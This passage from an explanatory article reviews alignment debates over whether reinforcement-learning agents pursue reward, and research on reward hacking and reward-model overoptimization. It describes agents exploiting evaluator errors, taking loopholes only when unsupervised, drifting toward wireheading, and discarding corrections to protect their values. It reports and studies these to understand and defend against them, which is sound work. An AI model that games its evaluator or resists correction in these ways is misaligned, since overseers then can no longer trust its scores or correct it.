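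Agents in training repeat whatever earned reward rather than exploring at random, so they drift towards the evaluator's errors if small errors lead to larger ones. Trainers also make frequent, systematic mistakes, such as preferring clean stones in the middle of the frame. The calculation favours values-executors only when the evaluator's serious errors are rare and hard to find by chance.

Turner had conceded that careful rewarding might be necessary, but it would last only until the agent is smart enough to steer its own training. A follow-up essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural" and says it is easy to describe plausible training that doesn't need it.

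Shah doubted that a values-executor is safe to leave alone once it has the right goal. He thought that if people could edit their own brains, several would be careless enough to destroy themselves. An agent that gets much smarter has to work out what its values mean in new circumstances and avoid changes that would damage them. He expected the agent to learn this caution from people, and a grader could learn it the same way.

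cfoster0 thought that values-executors still had an advantage, because designers have to do only one difficult thing, which is to make the agent's decisions depend on whether they lead to diamonds. With a grader-optimizer, they have to make its decisions depend on the grades, and they also need a grader that it can't exploit. The agent's idea of a diamond doesn't have to be impossible to fool, since the agent itself is trying not to be fooled.

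Shah granted that having one problem is usually better than having two, but he thought both of these came from the difficulty of accurately evaluating a model's plans. People must be able to do this to avoid rewarding the wrong things and instilling the wrong goal, and if they can, they already have a robust grader. Solving the problem for values-executors would therefore solve most of it for grader-optimizers.

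This argument assumes that both designs need about the same accuracy. Shah admitted that an 80% solution might be good enough to instil a goal, while a grader-optimizer might need more than 99%. If so, Turner's approach has an advantage even though both problems have the same source. None of the participants had measurements that could settle this.

By the end of their exchange, cfoster0 and Shah agreed that it wasn't obvious which design is more promising. cfoster0 still leaned towards values-executors. Even if people could read an agent's thoughts well enough to catch a grader-optimizer cheating, they would have to keep watching an agent that had no wish to stay under control. He would rather use that ability to give the agent the right goal. Shah said that if he had to choose, he would currently pick grader-optimizers, because people don't yet know which goal they would want to instil.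 A grader can be uncertain whether diamonds or sapphires are better, and give its highest score to a plan that helps people find out.

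## Since 2022: agents trained by reward that also score plans

Many agents are trained with an evaluator and also plan with a grader, though the dispute of late 2022 treated the two as alternatives. Rewards train a value function, which a planner then uses to score candidate plans. If reward only shapes an agent, as Turner's essays argue, such an agent need not care about reward. But it also picks whichever plan scores highest, which looks like the design he warned against.

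Byrnes raised this difficulty in response to the essays on graders. He agreed that searching for highly graded plans would probably end in catastrophe if the grader were simple and never updated. But a learned value function keeps changing as the agent gains experience, so it may become harder to fool as the agent gets better at planning. He thought Turner was right about one kind of grader but had extended the argument too far, to agents that work differently.

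### From rewards to scores for plans

The usual design is an actor-critic agent with a world model. The actor proposes actions, the world model predicts what would follow, and the critic is the value function. After each real step, a method called temporal-difference learning compares what the critic expected with what happened:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

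Here $r$ is the reward for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, $V$ is the critic's estimate of future reward, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The reward prediction error $\delta$ is positive when the outcome is better than the critic's estimate.

During planning no reward has arrived yet. The agent imagines $n$ steps and gives the plan the score

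$$\hat r_1 + \gamma \hat r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} \hat r_n + \gamma^n V(\hat s_n)$$

where the hats mark predictions. The last term stands in for everything beyond the point where the imagined steps stop. The evaluator plays no part in this calculation, but its past scores shaped $V$, and often the reward predictions too.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, is a well-known example. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, along with a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the result. The program learns by playing against itself, and after each game, training shifts the values towards the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and the probabilities towards the moves that the search explored most.

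To choose a move, AlphaZero runs several hundred short simulations. In each one it follows the tree of positions it has already explored, and at every position it takes the move with the largest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value found so far after move $a$, and $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for that move. $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count how often the search has visited the position and tried the move, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search includes this estimate in the averages of all the moves that led there. If the game is over, the search uses the real result instead.

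Suppose the network gives a value of 0.6 to the position after AlphaZero captures a queen, but the next three simulations reach a forced checkmate by the opponent and score −1 each. The average for the capture falls to (0.6 − 3) / 4 = −0.6, and the search turns to other moves, which corrects the network's mistake without changing the network.

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, plans without being given the rules. It learns a model that predicts rewards, values and good moves from an internal summary of the situation, and it searches using those predictions. Training therefore produces everything MuZero uses to choose a move, including its predictions of reward.

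### Gwern's objection

Gwern argued that reward is plainly the optimization target of a program like AlphaZero. Given enough time, the search would reach the real result at the end of every line of play, so errors in the network's estimates would no longer affect its choices. Gwern described the network as a cache, a store of results that the search would otherwise have to recompute. Go and chess programs of this kind will give up territory or pieces when they are ahead to make the win more certain, because their reward depends on winning, not on the margin.

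Turner disagreed even about AlphaZero, because a search guided by learned values might pursue something that correlated with reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces. He would have accepted the description if AlphaZero chose its moves mainly by searching on the reward signal itself.

How accurate each view is depends on how deep the search goes. When checkmate is two moves away, a few simulations can determine the outcome, and AlphaZero is then optimizing the real result. In the opening, almost every line of search ends in a network estimate, and an error in that estimate can decide the move. With more computing time, Gwern's description becomes more accurate.

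Neither case shows whether AlphaZero would choose reward without the task, which is how Turner defines a reward optimizer. Its search tree contains only board positions, with no branch in which someone has altered the scoring program, so the winner in every branch is also scored as the winner. AlphaZero resembles Dewey's observation-utility agent, which applies its evaluator to imagined futures and gives no weight to what the evaluator will later output.

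Turner notes that his essay covers only model-free policy-gradient methods, which excludes programs like AlphaZero. Gwern replied that Turner's claim fails even for those methods, because a model-free method can train a network that has learned to pursue reward by itself.

He illustrated this with a choice between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If the experimenter stops training and swaps the levers, it keeps pulling left forever. Suppose the experimenter instead trains a network with memory in the same way, but occasionally swaps the levers during training and lets the network observe its past rewards. When the levers are swapped after training, this network pulls the wrong one a few times, say five, and then switches, even though its parameters no longer change.

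Under some conditions, a careful statistician would also need about five unrewarded pulls to conclude that a swap was more likely than not. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 1,000. Each unrewarded pull multiplies those odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so five in a row bring them to 1,024 to 1,000. The network has learned to track where the reward is and go there, even though the training algorithm contains no model of levers.

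Gwern concluded that whether an agent learns to track reward depends on the environment, the amount of training and what the network can represent, as well as on the training algorithm. In his example, the experimenter kept moving the reward and showed it to the network, so tracking reward was the only strategy that worked. An agent that is always rewarded for the same task can succeed without tracking reward.

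### Plans inside a network that nobody built to plan

Researchers have since examined the internals of a network that learned to plan from reward alone. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez and colleagues at DeepMind used a model-free actor-critic method to train a recurrent network, which keeps an internal memory from one step to the next. They gave it no world model or search procedure, but it solved more puzzles when they let it run for extra steps before its first move, as a planner would.

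In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues found the plans themselves in the network's activations. They trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that read a fact off those activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, these predictions gave the researchers a map of the intended route before the network acted on it.

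The map improved during the extra thinking steps. The network extended routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and rerouted them when they ran into an obstacle. It developed this ability at around the same point in training as it began to benefit from extra thinking.

A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the plans. They built puzzles with a short route and a longer one, then added the probe's vectors for the longer route to the network's activations. The agent usually took the longer route. Taufeeque and colleagues had reported similar control over the agent's next moves in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (2024). They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in circles before a hard puzzle, which gives it more time to compute.

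In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism. Some of the network's learned filters extend a route one square at a time, which amounts to a small model of how things move. The strength of the activations along a route works much like a value function, because the network keeps whichever of two competing routes has the stronger activations.

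This supports part of Gwern's argument. Model-free training can produce a planner with its own internal scores, so designers can't rule out planning just because they never programmed any. But the plans the researchers decoded are about boxes and squares, not reward. The experiments gave the agent no way to get the reward without solving the puzzle, so they fit Turner's view of what such agents pursue as well as they fit Gwern's.

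### Motivated people and hedonists

If planning always involves some internal score, having one can't by itself make an agent a grader-optimizer. Byrnes separates two claims that he thinks Turner's essays conflate. One is that some score inside the agent determines which plan it chooses. In people, he roughly identifies this score with the feeling that something is a good idea. He considers this claim almost true by definition, since it amounts to saying that people do what they feel motivated to do.

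The other claim is that the agent wants the score itself. This is true of hedonists, who think about how to feel as good as possible and act accordingly, but not of people in general. A person's picture of the world includes both diamonds and their own feelings of approval, and their goals can be about either. In both cases, feelings of approval decide which plan they choose.

Turner answered that he had read the comment looking for the disagreement and hadn't found one.

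An agent with a learned critic can still turn into the hedonist. Byrnes describes its planner as maximizing something like a utility function at any moment, while a separate learning process keeps editing that function to predict reward better. The planner doesn't necessarily pursue reward on its own, but together with the learning process it behaves like a reward maximizer. Demski's point about prediction applies here, because nothing predicts reward better than the reward signal itself.

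He gave two reasons why learning may still not take an agent that far. First, in his account of the brain, an unexpected reward mostly adds value to whatever came to mind about half a second earlier, and the reward signal arrives too late for that. Second, once one concept predicts a reward correctly, no prediction error remains to add value to other concepts. For example, a child learns that candy brings pleasure and later learns that certain brain signals predict the same pleasure, but that knowledge alone doesn't make the child want the brain signals.

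In the diamond example, the same rule can produce both drift and stability. The critic has one weight for "there is a diamond" and another for "the evaluator will report a high score", and it values a plan by adding the weights that apply. Each trial ends with the reward, so the prediction error is the reward minus the prediction. The learning rate is 0.1.

At first the agent knows nothing about the evaluator, so mining activates only the diamond weight, which rises to 0.9. When the agent later finds out how the evaluator works, mining activates both weights, but the critic already predicts 0.9, so the high-score weight stays at 0. The agent knows that the evaluator would give the photograph 1.0, but its planner still assigns that plan a value of 0.

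Suppose the designers force the agent to explore. In each round, it puts up one photograph for a reward of 1.0, then mines one diamond for a reward of 0.9.

| Stage | Diamond weight | High-score weight | Planner's score for mining | Planner's score for the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 |
| After 1 round | 0.890 | 0.090 | 0.980 | 0.090 |
| After 60 rounds | −0.001 | 0.934 | 0.933 | 0.934 |
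| After very many rounds | −0.100 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

After the 60th round, the planner prefers the photograph. The diamond weight ends up negative because a diamond's only remaining effect on the prediction is the 0.1 that the evaluator deducts for dust and poor framing.

Until then, the planner prefers mining at the end of every round, so an agent free to choose would never have gone through the other rounds. It could still learn to care a little about how stones look on camera, since polishing them raises the score.

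Byrnes expected partial drift to be common, since many people want to feel good among other things. He expected complete drift to be very rare, since a person would have to lose every other desire.

Seth Herd, who has researched the role of dopamine in human decisions, expected intelligent agents to pursue reward more strictly than people do. He thinks people optimize for reward but do it badly, because they estimate future rewards from a few vivid scenes, and that a more capable planner would make better estimates. Someone in the discussion objected that very rational people often choose what they care about over their own pleasure. Herd's argument assumes that capable planners choose by predicted future reward, which is the point in dispute.

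Demski thought Byrnes's account perfectly reasonable, but found it hard to see what feedback could rule out wireheading. He advised against making reward the only kind of feedback an agent gets.

### How long should reward go on changing an agent?

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes framed this as a question of when to stop updating the critic. If reward keeps updating it forever, the agent's desires come to fit the reward function closely, including its mistakes. If the updates stop too early, the agent may have picked up the wrong desires or have no clear view about new situations. He called these outcomes over-sculpting and under-sculpting, and did not claim to know how to avoid both.

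In the table, the designers would want to stop before the first round. This works because the agent learned about diamonds first, but Byrnes doubts that designers can count on that order. He suspects that an agent would learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", since people visibly get annoyed when they catch it misleading them. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong desire. Ordinary techniques against overfitting don't help either, because they favour simple patterns and the intended desire may not be the simpler one.

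The agent can also stop this process. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. Smoking might well be rewarding, but he rejects the plan based on his present values, so he never experiences the reward that could change them. *Reward Function Design*, a collection of his ideas from December 2025, adds the example of people with an opioid addiction who take naltrexone and in effect edit their reward function to match what they want.

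Turner's diamond story relied on the agent protecting its values in this way. Byrnes points out that an agent with bad values will protect them just as well, by avoiding any experience that would correct them. What the agent protects also depends on which desires it formed first, and so perhaps on accidents of training. He considers this a minor problem compared with what happens to a fixed desire when the world changes.

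Suppose designers find the concept of human flourishing in a network and make the agent want it. When people judge whether a new way of life counts as flourishing, they consult their own feelings about it, so the concept seems to them to extend naturally to new cases. An agent without those feelings has only a set of associations, and new technology may create cases where those associations no longer occur together. One commenter doubted that this would be so hard, noting that language models such as Claude Opus already reason in some detail about unfamiliar moral cases. In his post, Byrnes answers a similar point by saying that such cases aren't truly new to a model trained on the internet, which is full of science fiction.

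### Rewards for thoughts

Byrnes doesn't expect a good stopping time to be enough, so he has turned to the reward function. Almost all reward functions in the research literature depend only on what an agent does or on the state of the world. He calls them "behaviorist" and argues that they eventually produce agents that behave well only while someone might catch them, since, for example, a penalty for lying that depends on detecting the lie is in practice a penalty for getting caught.

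People seem to work differently. Byrnes imagines a powerful being who offers to secretly vaporize a planet of happy aliens in return for a small bubble tea for his wife. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. In his account, part of the brain learns to recognize other people while they are physically present. When they are absent, it stops learning but still responds to thoughts about them, so a person doesn't gradually learn that harming absent people is fine.

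*Reward Function Design* illustrates the benefit with a spider example. Suppose an animal's reward function penalizes only the sight of a spider. The animal will learn to avoid the penalty by closing its eyes, much as the diamond agent uses a photograph. If a learned detector also triggers the penalty whenever the animal believes a spider is near, closing its eyes doesn't help.

Such a detector can also be wrong, and its mistakes may go uncorrected. Someone with a phobia of harmless garden spiders can meet thousands of them without getting over it, because the fear makes each encounter unpleasant, which seems to confirm the fear. Giving an agent such a detector protects it from some of the evaluator's mistakes but may make the detector's own mistakes permanent.

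In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, published alongside the collection, Byrnes asked other researchers to look for a reward function that would make an agent care about human welfare for its own sake, or to show that none exists. One commenter proposed mathematical recipes for goals that would keep an agent correctable. Byrnes replied that describing a good motivation and designing a reward function are different tasks. If designers could write the motivation down perfectly as code, they could give it directly to the planner and skip reinforcement learning.

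This explains why he keeps the evaluator in training despite his worries about it. Nobody can yet write the function a planner should use, so designers have to train one with rewards. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) lists ways that training one on the human pattern might fail. The agent could care about the wrong set of beings. Honesty and helpfulness might depend on a balance of power that wouldn't exist between people and a superintelligence, and desires about distant outcomes could displace the desire to act decently now.

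Later that month, in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, he answered the objection that reinforcement learning doesn't produce perfect reward maximizers. He accepted this but argued that an agent pursuing a mixture of other things is just as dangerous if concern for people isn't among them. If a supervisor's smile triggers the reward, he expected the agent to want smiles rather than want to be nice, because a smile is an easy concept to learn, comes just before the reward and closely matches it.

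This fits his earlier account of timing. The kindness comes too early to get the credit and the reward signal comes too late, so the credit goes to the visible sign in between, which in the diamond example is the camera image. Agents trained this way may seldom want reward itself, but they may still want the wrong thing.

He also thinks he and the supporters of shard theory often talk past each other, because the supporters mostly discuss model-free training without planning, while he expects advanced AI to plan. His warning doesn't cover today's language models, which he believes choose their actions mostly by imitating human data.

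### LeCun's cost module

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun proposed an architecture centered on planning with an evaluator. The actor suggests a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores how bad each state is. The actor adjusts the sequence to lower the total score, carries out the first action or the first few, and starts again.

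The cost module has two parts. Designers write the intrinsic cost, which is fixed and covers basic drives such as avoiding damage. A trainable critic predicts future intrinsic cost, so the agent can account for consequences beyond the steps it imagines. Evaluation therefore happens in both planning and training, but learning can't change the intrinsic cost, whereas in Byrnes's account it can change an agent's desires.

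Byrnes has argued that this proposal leaves the alignment problem unsolved. His FAQ cites its objective as one that would have obviously horrifying consequences if an agent ruthlessly maximized it. Someone has to write the intrinsic cost as code, and he says nobody knows how to write a function about the real world that would be safe to optimize that hard. He counts LeCun's company, AMI Labs, among the groups trying to build general AI in the most dangerous way.

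The FAQ also describes a danger from learned critics in general. If part of a reward function has never been triggered, it has had no influence on what the agent wants. A capable agent might then delete that part before it has any effect.

LeCun's design has some protection against this, because the planner applies the intrinsic cost directly to the states it imagines. If that cost penalizes injuring people, a plan that leads to an injury within the imagined steps will score badly even if the agent has never injured anyone. Beyond those steps, the planner relies on the critic alone, which can't have learned to predict a cost the agent has never incurred. The protection also requires the fixed code to recognize an injury in the world model's learned representation, which is the difficulty Hibbard had with his model-based utility functions.

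### Agents that judge their own updates

Byrnes's smoker judges a future change in his desires by the desires he has now. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) uses the same idea to explain why an agent that wants human flourishing wouldn't just make itself believe that people were flourishing. If a villain threatened to blow up the moon, someone who loved the moon wouldn't try to make himself believe that "the moon" was a paper circle taped to his ceiling, because, given what he values now, he would see no point in it. A commenter remarked that people deceive themselves in this way all the time.

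Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski built this kind of judgment into a learning algorithm in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Their agent starts with a rough value function that it learned where cheating was impossible. When a new experience brings a reward very different from what the agent predicted, it forecasts, before learning from the experience, how it would behave with and without that training. It scores both forecasts with its current values and discards the experience if the forecast with training scores worse.

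In the diamond example, the agent has just tried the photograph and received 1.0 where it expected 0. It predicts that more training on such experiences would turn it into an agent that puts up photographs. Using its present values, it scores that future 0 and a future of mining 0.9, so it discards the experience, and the drift shown in the table never begins. This extends current-reward-function optimization, which scores plans with the present reward function, to the agent's own training.

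The researchers tested the method mainly in small grid worlds. In one, an agent waters tomatoes but can also step onto a bucket that makes every tomato appear watered. In another, it can take a forbidden shortcut that brings a penalty only while a supervisor is present. A standard deep Q-learning agent learned to exploit such loopholes, while the modified agent kept doing the intended task and learning from the experiences it accepted.

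The method works only if the agent's rough values are good enough for it to recognize the loophole as bad. The researchers ensured this by choosing where the agent learned first. That is easy in a grid world but much harder when an agent learns from the internet or from people's ratings. An agent that already valued sharp camera images would apply the same test to a penalty for taking photographs, predict that the penalty would make it take fewer, and discard the correction.

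## Since 2022: measuring how optimization exploits an imperfect evaluator

Turner and Shah disagreed in late 2022 about how accurate an evaluator has to be. Neither had measurements to settle it, but other researchers were starting to collect some. These researchers usually take an evaluator with known errors, optimize against it harder and harder, and record what happens to the true result.

### Picking the best of many plans

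The simplest case needs only statistics. Suppose the true values of plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the evaluator adds an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. A planner picks the highest-scoring of 100 plans. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winner's score averages about 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55.

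Only half of that is true value. For normally distributed errors, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a general rule. If true value $X$ and error $Z$ both have mean 0, a plan with score $s$ has an expected true value of

$$E[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the winner is worth about 1.77 on average, compared with 2.51 under a perfect evaluator. A planner that takes the score at face value overestimates the winner's worth, but it still does far better than picking at random, and would do even better with more plans to choose from.

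That changes when the errors have heavier tails than the true values, meaning that very large errors are much more common than equally large true values. Suppose a second evaluator judges 999 plans in 1,000 perfectly and adds an error between 100 and 10,000 to the remaining one. If any candidates have such an error, one of them wins. Its true value averages 0, because the error is unrelated to the plan's quality. The winner's expected true value is therefore the expected true value of the best of $n$ plans, multiplied by $0.999^n$, the chance that no candidate has a huge error.

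| Plans considered | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's true value, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

Designers who compared the two evaluators on thirty plans would almost certainly prefer the second. It is the better choice for a planner that considers ten plans at a time, but it is useless for one that considers 10,000.

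The same problem can arise in training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 result by Thomas Kwa and colleagues that reinforcement learning from human feedback can go wrong when the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, even with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

### One reward model, used in both places

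Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI ran an early direct comparison of the two uses. They started with a language model of 1.2 billion parameters that follows written instructions. Measuring true quality would have required a great many human judgments, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. For each pair of answers, the gold model's scores determined which was labelled better. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers for the proxy's score and checked the results against the gold score.

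Reinforcement learning uses the proxy during training, while best-of-$n$ sampling uses it when the model answers. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one that the proxy scores highest.

To measure how far each method had moved from the original model, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the answers that the new system gives and averages the logarithm of how much more likely the new system is to give them than the old one. For best-of-$n$ there is an exact formula. Rank all possible answers by proxy score on a scale $u$ from 0 to 1. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, while the best of $n$ has the density $n u^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1. The average of $\log u$ under that density is $-1/n$, so

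$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,E[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives a divergence of about 3.6 for 100 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. It grows slowly because best-of-$n$ only returns answers that the original model could have written.

With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, two formulas fit the change in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\quad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

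The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. With both methods, the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start of optimization, where it has an infinite slope.

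The formulas also imply different speeds of decline. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at $e \approx 2.72$ times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to produce the same gain, and more to do the same damage. But training can change a model's answers in ways that add to the divergence without affecting either score, so this difference doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to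 reach the same gold score as best-of-$n$, but it peaked at a higher gold score.

This evidence suggests that applying the evaluator during training rather than during use changes the details but doesn't prevent the decline. In the diamond example, training was safe because the agent never tried the photograph. Here the evaluator's errors were common enough to turn up in training as well.

One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top choice was a sentence about tornadoes and swirling debris, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top choice described a pothole. The gold model scored that answer 0.55, higher than the sponge, so it makes mistakes too. The experiment measures only the gap between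 the two reward models, not any gap between the gold model and what people want.

Larger proxies were harder to exploit, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and so gained less from optimization than the smaller policy, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalizing divergence during training had about the same effect as stopping early.

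Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate that, under some simplifying assumptions, retraining the reward model on fresh judgments $k$ times during optimization adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. They didn't test the estimate, but it is consistent with Byrnes's view that an evaluator is harder to fool if it keeps learning.

Such curves show how fast each use of an evaluator degrades the true result, but not what the resulting agent wants. Best-of-$n$ doesn't change the language model, so its losses come from selection alone, and nothing in the system has to want a high score. A policy trained by reinforcement learning might have learned to write long answers, to care about scores or something else, and any of these could produce the same curve. To tell these apart, researchers would have to offer the trained model a choice between earning reward and doing the task,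 which Gao and colleagues didn't do.

### How much optimization an evaluator can support

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for the true result. A quadratic in $d$ fit about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

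Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true value with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted divergence, the average gain can't exceed

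$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The data term comes from the same calculation as best-of-$n$. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and provide no information about any others. Even perfect use of the data can therefore only pick the best of those relevant answers. Designers should let the divergence grow roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a tighter limit gives up possible gains and a looser one risks overoptimization.

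The proof doesn't cover generalization to new answers, which real reward models depend on, so the experiments matter more. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit the peak gain with an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for $\sqrt{M}$ and 0.571 for $M$. $\log M$ fit almost as well, at 0.990, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ was the better fit for the larger proxies.

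Either way, the benefit of extra data grows slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues represented reinforcement learning by reweighting the sampled answers towards high proxy scores, without training any policies. This approximates the best policy that training could reach, but not the path it would take.

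### More samples, fewer correct answers

On reasoning problems, researchers can check answers directly, so they don't need a gold model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, write up to 512 answers per question, and used a learned reward model to choose among them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of chosen answers that were correct peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers per question. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

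Yu, Wu and Block tried to fix this with a penalty for unfamiliar answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers to GSM8K questions. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike those on which the reward model is reliable, so they subtracted the prediction error from the reward model's score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of samples, then at 512 samples.

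| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty improved results on every test, including the two it wasn't trained for. But on those two, the system did better without the reward model's score, so selecting for that score made results worse. Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer the reward model ranks first out of 1,000 is long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moves it down to 996th. In another example, with a different question, the penalty moves a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first.

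Another remedy is to select less greedily. Soft best-of-$n$ picks answer $i$, with score $r_i$, with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-$n$. In the diamond example, the photograph scores 1.0, mining 0.9 and doing nothing 0. Under ordinary best-of-$n$, the agent never mines. At $\lambda = 10$ it mines 27% of the time, and it mines most often, 42% of the time, when $\lambda$ is about 2.2. Even then it chooses the photograph 52% of the time, because softening keeps the evaluator's ranking and only makes the choice less dependent on it.

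Khalaf and colleagues developed a procedure called HedgeTune to find the best setting. It needs true scores for a sample of answers, so designers need careful judgments at least once. In one test, they used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only about the top 5%, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. With about 50 samples or more, the tuned soft selection got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$. They also trained proxies with 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons. When selecting by one of these proxies eventually lowered the true reward, HedgeTune found a setting near the peak. When a proxy was bad throughout, the best choice was to ignore it.

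They describe the rise and fall as inevitable, but their theorem shows only that, for a bounded true reward, the average result has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. The average can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

The case against best-of-$n$ also depends on what designers want from it. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) considers how often the chosen answer beats an alternative in a direct comparison, instead of its average true reward. By that measure, best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal under mild conditions. Its performance can still decline if $n$ is too large, and the paper proposes a variant that provably avoids this decline.

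Learned evaluators can also guide a search while an answer is still incomplete. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared unguided repeated sampling with search in which learned verifiers chose which partial solutions to continue. With one sample, guidance from a verifier that scores individual steps raised performance by over 20% in one comparison, but the advantage disappeared as the number of samples grew. At 32 samples, search guided by a verifier that predicts the final outcome was about 10% behind repeated sampling on GSM8K and about 20% behind on MATH, a harder set.

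AlphaZero shows the opposite pattern because its search can reach the end of a game and use the real result. A search over proofs or essays that uses only a learned verifier has no such result to correct the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier wrongly rejects a good first step, the search may miss every solution that begins with that step.

The studies by Gao, Khalaf, Yu, Aouad and their colleagues used language models with between 1.2 and 6 billion parameters to write the answers, which is small by the standards of 2026. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the evaluator on purpose, and that their curves might not hold for models that could.

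### Why the true result turns down

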